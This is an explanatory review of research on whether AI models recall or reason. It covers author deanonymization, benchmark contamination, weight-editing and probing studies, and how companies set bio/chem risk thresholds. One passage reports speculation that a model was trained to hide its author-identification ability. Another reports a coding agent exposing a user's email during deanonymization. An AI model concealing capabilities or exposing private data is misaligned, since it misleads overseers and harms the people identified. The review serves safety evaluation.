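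A model's rating of how familiar a person's name was predicted these successes even better than activity did. The researchers asked for this rating in a separate conversation, giving the model only the name or username and a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76 percent of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. As with faces, the model apparently needs to have stored something about a person to identify them, even from new text.

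Models know famous names and guess them often, which could produce some of this pattern. But such guessing would also attribute many other people's texts to famous writers, and Fable 5.2 seldom did so with confidence. When it rated its confidence at 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time. Only 0.3 percent of its answers were wrong and given with at least 80 percent confidence. These rates might be worse for texts by people who publish little, who were not the study's main subject.

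### Reasoning about half-remembered writers

Desai and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. For this test they used 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right account, grouped by its earlier rating of its familiarity with that account.

| Familiarity with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
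| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

Extra reasoning made little difference for accounts very familiar to the model and helped most with slightly familiar ones. The gain for slightly familiar accounts is uncertain because there were only 19 of them, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most in this group. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models retrieve rare facts more than common ones.

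The model might recognize a writer's style, or it might know who works on a topic. The researchers tried to separate these explanations using 34 new papers on language technology. When Opus 5.5 was given five keywords and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors in 12 percent of cases. It did so in 53 percent of cases when given the title and abstract, and in 76 percent when given the full text and asked who wrote the paper. Knowledge of the field evidently explains many of the correct answers. But an abstract also carries some of its authors' style, and the full text adds technical detail as well as style, so style alone can't be assumed to explain the increase from 53 to 76 percent.

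Some texts contain obvious clues to who wrote them. In 106 of 1,559 published reviews from scientific journals, the reviewer cited their own work, usually with their name in the citation. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80 percent of those 106 reviews and in 17 percent of the others.

Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite texts so as to hide the author's style but keep the meaning. For 398 private reviews contributed by six researchers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon at naming the author fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent. For research papers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 fell only from 35 to 31 percent. Wording seems to matter a great deal for identifying reviewers, while paper authors are identifiable mostly from content. The rewriting may also have removed a few revealing details, so the drop for reviews may overstate the effect of style.

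### Refusing to name an author

After Anthropic replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, people who repeated the April experiments reported many more refusals. Opus 4.7 had often recognized one writer whom Opus 4.8 never identified correctly, even when it agreed to guess. Some suspected that Anthropic had trained the new model to conceal its ability to identify writers. Others pointed out that Opus 4.8 was also worse at unrelated tasks. Wrong guesses fit both explanations, and these trials are too small to distinguish between them.

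Desai and colleagues provide a clearer case because they tested one model in two settings. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 through the API. Since the model was the same, differences in its knowledge of the Reddit users can't explain the gap. The API was also the safer choice because, in an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address while working out who had written one of that person's own texts.

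## Looking for recall in the training data and inside the model

Researchers testing geolocation, chemistry and identification mostly infer recall from a model's answers. Those who have the model's training data can instead search it for the test items, and those who have its weights can look for signs of recall inside the model. Anyone who can switch a model's reasoning on and off can see which questions reasoning helps with. Each method misses some kinds of recall.

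### Matching test questions to training text

The usual search looks for test questions whose text overlaps with the training data. A program takes every run of, say, eight consecutive tokens in a question, looks it up in the training data, and then gives the question a contamination score between 0 and 1. One common formula divides the length of the longest unbroken match by the length of the question, so a 40-token question with a 12-token match scores 0.3. The tester chooses a threshold and treats every question that scores above it as contaminated.

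Some matches are accidental, such as stock phrases that appear in thousands of documents, but others are revealing even though they are short. One school mathematics question is about how many wheels remain after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the training data of Meta's Llama 1 models contained the words "cars and 73 motorcycles". Of the four models, only the two largest answered correctly.

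In 2024, Singh and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the overlap between test questions and training data, using 13 benchmarks and seven models whose training data they could search. Counting only the longest match worked best overall, because adding up short matches from unrelated documents flagged many uncontaminated questions. Requiring longer matches missed real contamination. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, 68 percent of the questions had a match of at least eight tokens but only 34 percent had one of at least ten, and the additional matches were associated with higher scores.

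Singh and colleagues estimated that contamination had raised the largest Llama model's score by 18 points on a programming test and by 25 points on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, up to about half the questions had matches in the training data, but these had no measurable effect on any model's score.

These estimates are correlations, and matched questions may be easier than the rest. Singh and colleagues also chose the scoring method and threshold that gave the clearest effect for each benchmark, which probably overstates the gains somewhat.

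*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of three older models with 7 billion parameters, seems to show the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues counted an MMLU question as memorized if a model could write out its answer options word for word after seeing the question, the benchmark's name and five examples. Accuracy was 47 percent lower on these questions than on the others. They conclude that rote learning differs from acquiring real ability.

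A simpler explanation may be that the models copied the answer options from the five examples instead of recalling them. MMLU has 895 questions about moral scenarios that all share the same four options, so a model could copy them if the examples came from the same subject. These questions could make up nearly all of the 909 to 982 that counted as memorized, and small models of that period often did little better than chance on them.

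### Checking what a model writes against its training data

A search can also start from a model's output. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) did this with three models whose developers had published all the training data. For each output, a program found the passages that also occur word for word in the training data. The largest model, OLMo 3 32B, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, and building a searchable index of them took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

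Short matches with the training data are weak evidence of recall, because even sentences that were not in the data shared runs of about seven tokens with it on average. The longest of these runs was 49 tokens, so Barmina and colleagues measured how often an output contained a match of at least 50.

| What the model received | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
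| A sentence close to the subjects of the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure comes from OLMo 3. Without a prompt, it often wrote out programming exercises and code that occur many times in its training data. Given the opening of a document, the models reproduced its next 50 tokens in only 1 to 2 percent of cases. Most of the long matches in that setting came from other documents.

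So these models seldom copied long passages in reply to ordinary sentences. This is weak evidence of how often they recalled facts, because a person's name or a boiling point takes only a few tokens. They were also base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and that training may change how much they copy.

Outsiders cannot repeat the check on most commercial models because the companies keep their training data secret. Most models with downloadable weights also come without their data. Even if the data were public, a text search would be of limited use for geolocation, because it can find the caption of a photograph but not the photograph itself.

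### Facts that a text search misses

A search for a question's wording can miss documents that contain the answer, so a missing match shows only that the wording is absent. Suppose a tester searches the training data for any eight consecutive tokens of "At what temperature does ethanol boil at normal pressure?" The data might include a table with the entry "ethanol, 78 °C" and a German textbook that gives the boiling point while explaining how to distil alcohol. The search would miss both, although the model could have learned the answer from either one.

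Newer tools can find inexact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates changed, added or missing words, and lists 36 apparently contaminated benchmark items that only this kind of search flagged. Manual checks confirmed a number of them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searches OLMo 3's training data by meaning. A program finds the training texts most similar to each test item, and a language model judges whether they are the same problem. The model identified almost all the pairs that the researchers had labelled as equivalent, but in one collection of programming problems it missed 30 percent of those they had labelled as partial matches.

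Looser searches make it harder to say what counts as contamination. Singh and colleagues point out that a model can answer factual questions only if its training data contains the facts in some form. A copy of the test question is contamination, but a textbook sentence stating the same fact is what the model is supposed to learn from. For a test of hazardous knowledge, finding such a sentence shows that the model could have learned the fact, but not that it did. Training the same model without the relevant texts, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, gives much stronger evidence.

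### An answer that is ready before the model writes

A model's internal activity might reveal recall even when nobody can search its training data. Wang and colleagues looked for differences in internal activity between the benchmarks they had classed as knowledge-centric and those classed as reasoning-centric. They scored 16 models on the 24 benchmarks, but many of the internal measurements come from only one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

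One promising measure depended largely on how the questions ended. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers recorded how many values in each layer were close to zero when the model reached the end of a question. In the early layers, this number differed considerably between benchmarks. But when the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed a great deal. With or without the added word, the measure did not reliably separate knowledge from reasoning.

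A second method gave clearer results. Wang and colleagues trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the correct option from the model's internal state just before it began to answer. They compared the probe's accuracy with a baseline of always choosing the most common option. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe beat the baseline by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 22 points on a set of biomedical questions, compared with 18 points on logic questions and 11 on mathematics questions. For two other models, it barely beat the baseline on logic and mathematics. The contrast between the two kinds of question persisted when the researchers swapped the instructions given with each kind.

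This is consistent with models recalling some answers at once and working out others step by step. It also agrees with evidence from Boppana and colleagues that a model's final answer on MMLU is often predictable early. But the science questions may have been easier, and a probe cannot find an answer that the model doesn't have. Four benchmarks are too few to separate difficulty from recall. Wang and colleagues make no causal claim, because they observed the models' internal activity without changing it.

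In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", and accuracy on SciQ fell sharply in all six models tested. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect. They take this as a sign that models rely on matching memorized options instead of deriving the answer. The models may also have been reluctant to choose "none of the above", or they may have known the facts well enough to recognize an answer but not to produce it.

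### Removing weights linked to memorization

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) altered a model to see which of its abilities got worse. Their main language model was OLMo 2 7B, which has public training data.

Their method depends on how sensitive a model is to small changes in its weights. Any combination of changes is a "direction", and a direction has high curvature if a small move along it makes the model's predictions much worse. The model's predictions on a single memorized passage are very sensitive to changes in a few directions. But each passage depends on different directions, so these have low curvature when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts rely on, such as those used for grammar, still have high curvature on average.

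The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model to estimate the average curvature. They then split the weights in parts of three late layers into components and ranked these by curvature. They kept the top components that together accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They needed examples of memorized text only to decide which layers to edit and how strongly.

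Before the edit, the model could complete almost all of a set of memorized passages from its training data, but afterwards it could complete only 3.4 percent of them. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions, open-book | 93–99% |
| Factual questions, closed-book | 74–86% |
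| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The contrast between open-book and closed-book questions is the result most relevant to recall. The edited model could still answer a question when given a text containing the answer, but it was less able to answer from memory. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without biology papers had the same weakness to a greater degree.

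The edit reduced the model's recall of rarer facts the most. The edited model was almost as good as before at naming a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent. If this holds more widely, a model's knowledge of obscure people or places depends on weights that few other tasks use.

The edit is an imperfect test for recall. If a model does worse on a task after the edit, the task depends on narrowly used weights, but not necessarily on stored answers. Arithmetic is an example. One problem asks for the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, but then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220. The unedited model had followed the same steps and reached the correct total of 260. Merullo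 and colleagues cannot tell whether the model memorized common sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that have few other uses.

This experiment used small language models. Repeating it on a commercial model would require access to the weights, which the developer has but outside testers usually do not.

### When more thinking helps a model remember

Outside testers can often vary how much a model reasons before it answers. In 2024, the evidence suggested that varying it might separate recall from reasoning fairly well. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of step-by-step reasoning with direct answering from 110 papers. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

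Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models themselves. On MMLU, as much as 95 percent of the improvement from asking for step-by-step reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in either their text or the model's response. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the reasoning scores of 14 of their 16 models but the knowledge scores of only nine.

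Experiments from 2026 show that thinking can help a model remember as well as reason, so a task may be mainly recall even if more thinking improves the score. Lermen and colleagues used a weaker form of the argument that such an improvement rules out recall as the main explanation when they said that memorization alone could not explain their deanonymization results.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, so each model had the same stored knowledge in both conditions. They asked two sets of factual questions, 2,000 in total, most of which need no intermediate steps. Reasoning improved all three models' results on both sets. On the harder set, questions labelled complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few complex questions for a firm comparison.

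To find out why, the researchers replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| What came before the answer | Correct on the harder questions | Correct on the easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless text produced most of the improvement in single answers. Part of this improvement may come from switching to the reasoning mode, but repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, probably because each additional token gives the model more computation before it answers. Content mattered more when the researchers let the model try up to 100 times and checked whether any of its answers was right. On that measure, filler text never did as well as real reasoning.

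Reasoning seems to help a model recall a fact by first producing related facts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the first nine kings in order and then correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly. When they supplied meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

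Going through a numbered list could be considered a simple kind of reasoning, but another question required no counting. The model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and correctly answered 2018 with it, although its reasoning was little more than a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that it could not run. It also answered 2018 after repeated filler text, but answered incorrectly after a single "Let me think." The result on one question could be luck, but the averages show the same pattern.

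Recalling an answer this way can also fail. When all the checkable facts in the model's reasoning were true, it answered 41 percent of the harder questions correctly, compared with 26 percent when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

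### Stored facts that a model cannot reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated how many facts models have stored but cannot readily recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage leading up to each one. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it without reasoning. A fact counted as known only if the model could also correctly answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model should be able to say where Oasis played its first concert, and which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

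The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of them. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. These percentages depend on a strict standard, under which a model gets no credit for a fact if it fails any of the four questions. The passages may also have made some answers easier to guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

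These findings are more consistent with those from 2024 than they first appear. Many of the tests Sprague and colleagues used were multiple-choice, and seeing the correct answer among the options can help a model recall a fact it could not produce unaided. Calderon and colleagues found that models had no particular trouble with reverse questions when they could choose from a list. Newer models have also had more training in reasoning, though mostly on mathematics and programming. They may still not use reasoning well to recall facts, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that explicitly asking them to think step by step helps with factual questions but is unnecessary for mathematics.

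If a model does better with more thinking, the gain may therefore come from recall, reasoning or both. Testing it with reasoning switched off can also miss facts that it would give after some thought.

Testers could separate the two effects better by varying the amount of thinking in an open-book test. If a model is given all the facts it needs and still improves with more thinking, better recall is an unlikely explanation. If the gain disappears once the facts are supplied, thinking had probably helped mainly by helping the model recall them. For geolocation, testers could give the model a guide to bollards, road markings and plants, then compare its answers at low and high effort.

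## Whether the route to an answer changes the risk

If a model tells a stalker which street a photograph shows, the person who lives there is in the same danger whether the model remembered the street or worked it out. The difference between recall and reasoning therefore does not change the risk from an answer that a model has already given. But a risk assessment also has to predict answers that nobody has tested, and knowing whether a model recalled or reasoned can help with that.

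### The case for ignoring the route

The harm comes from the answer, and most ways of preventing it don't depend on whether the model remembered the answer or derived it. A filter that blocks questions about a poison, for example, works equally well in both cases. Lermen and colleagues argued similarly that memorization would not make their deanonymization results less of a threat.

Testers can also rarely tell whether a model recalled an answer or reasoned its way to it. Models' explanations of how they found a place are unreliable, and extra thinking can improve recall as well as reasoning. A company that discounted recalled answers would be basing a safety decision on that uncertain judgment.

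OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a computer security test in which models try to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, and OpenAI suspects that old flaws in the training data inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that one to run its own code. This contaminates the result as a measure of skill at the assigned task, but the attack could still have worked against anyone using that version of the software.

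### Predicting targets that nobody tested

Suppose that a share *w* of real targets is familiar to a model, and that its hit rate is *a* on familiar targets and *b* on unfamiliar ones. Then

overall hit rate = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

If one model finds 90 percent of familiar targets and 10 percent of unfamiliar ones, and another finds half of each, both score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of the two kinds.

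| Share of familiar targets (invented) | Model that depends on familiarity | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |

Claude Fable 5.2 showed a gap this large between very active Reddit users and occasional ones, so a test on the active users would greatly overstate the danger to occasional users. But for a question about a well-known substance, nearly every real request concerns a familiar target, so the overall hit rate is close to *a*.

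A defender of the indifference argument can accept all this and ask for tests on obscure targets as well as famous ones. This is a fair reply because a tester can measure *a* and *b* without knowing how the model reached any answer. Knowing the route is more useful when testers can't test the model on the targets that matter, such as dangerous procedures or people who have not agreed to be found.

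### Taking facts out of the training data

If a model can produce a hazardous fact only by recalling it, its developer can remove the danger by keeping the fact out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained small models on data filtered in this way, and the models scored close to chance on closed-book biology questions. Filtering out specialist papers achieves much less if a model can derive the same answers from ordinary textbooks.

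Filtering photographs out of the training data looks unpromising, even as a way to prevent recall. Deleting one picture of a road changes little when dozens of others show the same road, and a developer can't remove every picture of roofs, hedges and road markings without ruining the model for legitimate uses.

Removing information about people from training data might work better, since Fable 5.2 identified none of the conference reviewers whose names it rated as unfamiliar. OpenAI states that it filters Astra's training data partly to reduce personal information. But filtering protects people mainly against models that work without search, because a model with a search tool can look up what the filter removed, as GPT-4 did with news articles about the Swiss court rulings.

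### What a model adds to a search engine

A recalled fact often adds little, because the facts models remember best, such as boiling points, tend to be the easiest to find with a search engine. But recall can add a great deal when the user doesn't know what to search for, even if the fact has been public for years. A picture of a hillside or a page of unsigned prose doesn't come with search terms. Image search helps if similar pictures are online, but there is no equally simple way to look up a writer's style. A novice may also not know that a useful fact exists.

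Recall can also help someone avoid notice, because running a downloaded model on their own hardware leaves no record with a search or AI company. Downloadable models named some of the people in Wen and Li's fictional interviews without any search, so this is already a realistic concern for people with some public profile.

### Problems that have no stored answer

Memorized solutions are of limited use when the problem is new. To see whether Astra could attack flaws it had not learned about in training, OpenAI built another test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training cutoff. Astra produced working attacks much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

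In this case the route changes who is at risk. Updating the software protects people against a flaw the model remembers, once a fix is available, but not against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

### Known and new weapons in company policies

AI companies make a related distinction when they assess how dangerous a model is. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, for "non-novel" weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

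The higher threshold covers novel weapons capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic revised this higher threshold in May 2026 to better match the danger it has in mind. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification.

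OpenAI's version is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. A model has High capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them create "known biological or chemical threats". It has Critical capability if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a "regulated or novel biological threat" from start to finish without human help.

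The levels have different consequences. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use when a model reaches the novel-weapons threshold, and to share the most worrying routes to such weapons with policymakers.

Several 2026 models are at the lower level. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's categories, lists Claude Mythos Preview as probably having crossed the non-novel threshold, partly because its information saves even experts substantial time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November and rates both as High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model's biological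 capabilities as a mixture of changes from earlier models, without a distinct leap.

### How OpenAI tests for the two levels

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the held-out tests for High capability from those for Critical capability, which are of a different kind. One of the tests for High is TroubleshootingBench, which has questions about altered, unpublished laboratory procedures. GPT-6 Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after an adjustment for refusals, both above the reference mark of 36.4 percent.

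To test for the Critical threshold, OpenAI mostly uses facts that the model should not have seen in training. Three of the four tests in the table use experimental results that scientists had not yet published. The last column gives the released model's result or, where OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse, the better of the two. The scales differ from row to row.

| What the model must predict | Preliminary mark for concern | GPT-6 Astra |
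|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used to carry genes package their DNA | 0.60 or more | 0.53 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein (unpublished) | 0.60 or more | 0.40 |
| How readily harmless stand-ins for three bat coronaviruses enter cells (unpublished) | 0.75 or more | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (unpublished) | 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

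In the human protein test, OpenAI gave the model the results for about half of the mutations and kept the well-studied ones out of the half it had to predict, so a model could not score well by remembering published values. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, which is some evidence that it was not yet good at anticipating new biological results. The thresholds are rough, and OpenAI expects to change them. A survey of 14 outside experts helped set three of them.

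*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test of GPT-6.2. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. Using unpublished results is a clean way to keep the answers out of the model's training data, but 21 results are too few to measure any but large differences between models.

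### Known threats can require reasoning

Known and new threats don't divide neatly into tests of recall and tests of reasoning. Even a known procedure can require reasoning, because published instructions don't cover everything that can go wrong. If a person's cell cultures keep dying, for example, someone has to work out why, and the answer depends on what that person did.

New threats can also depend on recall. Much of a leading specialist's value comes from remembering results that few other people know. A model trained on the whole literature might combine two obscure findings that no one person had in mind together, and it would do so mostly through recall.

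OpenAI's Critical level includes the fully automated production of regulated threats, so it isn't confined to new ones either. Both companies define their levels by the user's skill as well as the threat's novelty. The lower levels are about people with basic training, and the higher levels are mostly about experts or well-funded teams. A model that helps experts with known weapons, or novices with unfamiliar ones, doesn't fit neatly into these levels.

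In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company worried more about people replicating what experts already know than about completely new threats (Fortune, 2025).

Some evaluators do not try to separate recall from reasoning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) assessed 18 models and grouped hazardous knowledge, reasoning and willingness to refuse under one heading for biology and another for chemistry. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models belonged in its yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. A combined assessment may be enough to place a model in a zone, but it gives little guidance on whether filtering the training data would help.

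### Novices in a real laboratory

A model can pass knowledge tests without helping anyone do something harmful, so some researchers have directly measured how much models help (uplift). In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Both studies used written planning and information tasks, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for the people with the model.

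In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison into a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked there in four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of relevant experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first got the same four hours of training in using language models.

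The tasks represented the steps needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants made a virus modified to carry a gene for a fluorescent protein. They received goals without instructions and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

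| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with models and five without completed all three tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore does not prove that the models gave no help.

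The cell-growing task provides the best evidence that the models helped. The difference between the full groups was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025), but excluding dropouts can bias a comparison. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

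Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task with a model was 1.4 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end may be the most useful figure in the study, because it makes a several-fold improvement unlikely for these models and users.

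The chat records suggest why the help was limited. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. During the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

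### From a knowledge score to harm

The models' strong results on written tests probably influenced the experts who predicted that models would more than double the completion rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests overstate the benefit to novices, because specialists write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

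On 17 July 2025, while the trial was still under way, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry. That decision does not contradict the trial, since ChatGPT agent isn't among the models listed for it, and a company may prefer caution while evidence is missing. But a High rating is not itself evidence that novices succeed more often in a laboratory.

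The trial is also old for this field. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 57.8 percent of the Virology Capabilities Test questions it did not refuse, more than twice the virologists' average. A repeat with current models could well find a larger effect, especially with participants who have used AI models for years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Automation could narrow the gap between knowing a laboratory procedure and being able to carry it out. Turner describes a test in which GPT-6.2 carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms. If a model can direct real equipment, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter much less.

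### When one answer is enough

None of this applies to locating photographs or naming people. A novice who learns a fact about a virus still has months of difficult work ahead, while a stalker who learns an address may have no technical work left to do. Testing whether a model can correctly locate a photograph or name a person is therefore close to testing whether it can cause harm.

This affects safeguards too. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's research suggests that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, so the company can look for patterns of prolonged misuse. A stalker may send one photograph and ask where it was taken, just as a curious tourist would. There may then be no pattern to detect, so the system has to decide correctly on the first request.

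Facts about poisons are in between. Some harmful acts might need only one fact and an easily obtained substance, while others need skilled production. A single "chemistry" rating can hide this difference.

A trial of uplift in geolocation would be much easier to run than the laboratory trial. Volunteers could supply unpublished photographs of their own streets, and other participants would try to find the locations with or without a model. The researchers should record the time taken as well as the success rate, because a persistent person can often find a place without AI.

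### Measuring against what people already have

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could do without it. Supporters of this measure argue that a model which only repeats public information should not count as a new danger. They have a point, because otherwise every library would also count as a new danger. The trial by Hong and colleagues follows the same logic by giving both groups internet access.

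The usual objection is that public facts can still be slow and expensive to use. In an invented example, an investigator spends three hours on each photograph, charges 120 dollars and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a model costs ten cents per photograph and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The investigator might be the better choice for a single photograph, but someone with 12,000 dollars and a large collection could have the investigator locate 80 photographs or the model locate 48,000. Every clue is public in both cases, but only the model makes it practical to search for thousands of strangers.

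Under OpenAI's definition, a "net new" outcome must be impossible with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A model could therefore add risk without supplying any fact that was hard to find. It would be enough to enable a novice to do an expert's work, or to reduce a month of work to an afternoon.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses a world with only the best models of 2023. If companies instead compared each model with the latest models already on the market, almost every release would look harmless. Ten successive models that each cut the time for a task by 10 percent would together cut it by 65 percent, although each added little by itself.

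Competition makes a fixed baseline hard to keep. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on what several developers do, and that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if others do not. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk.
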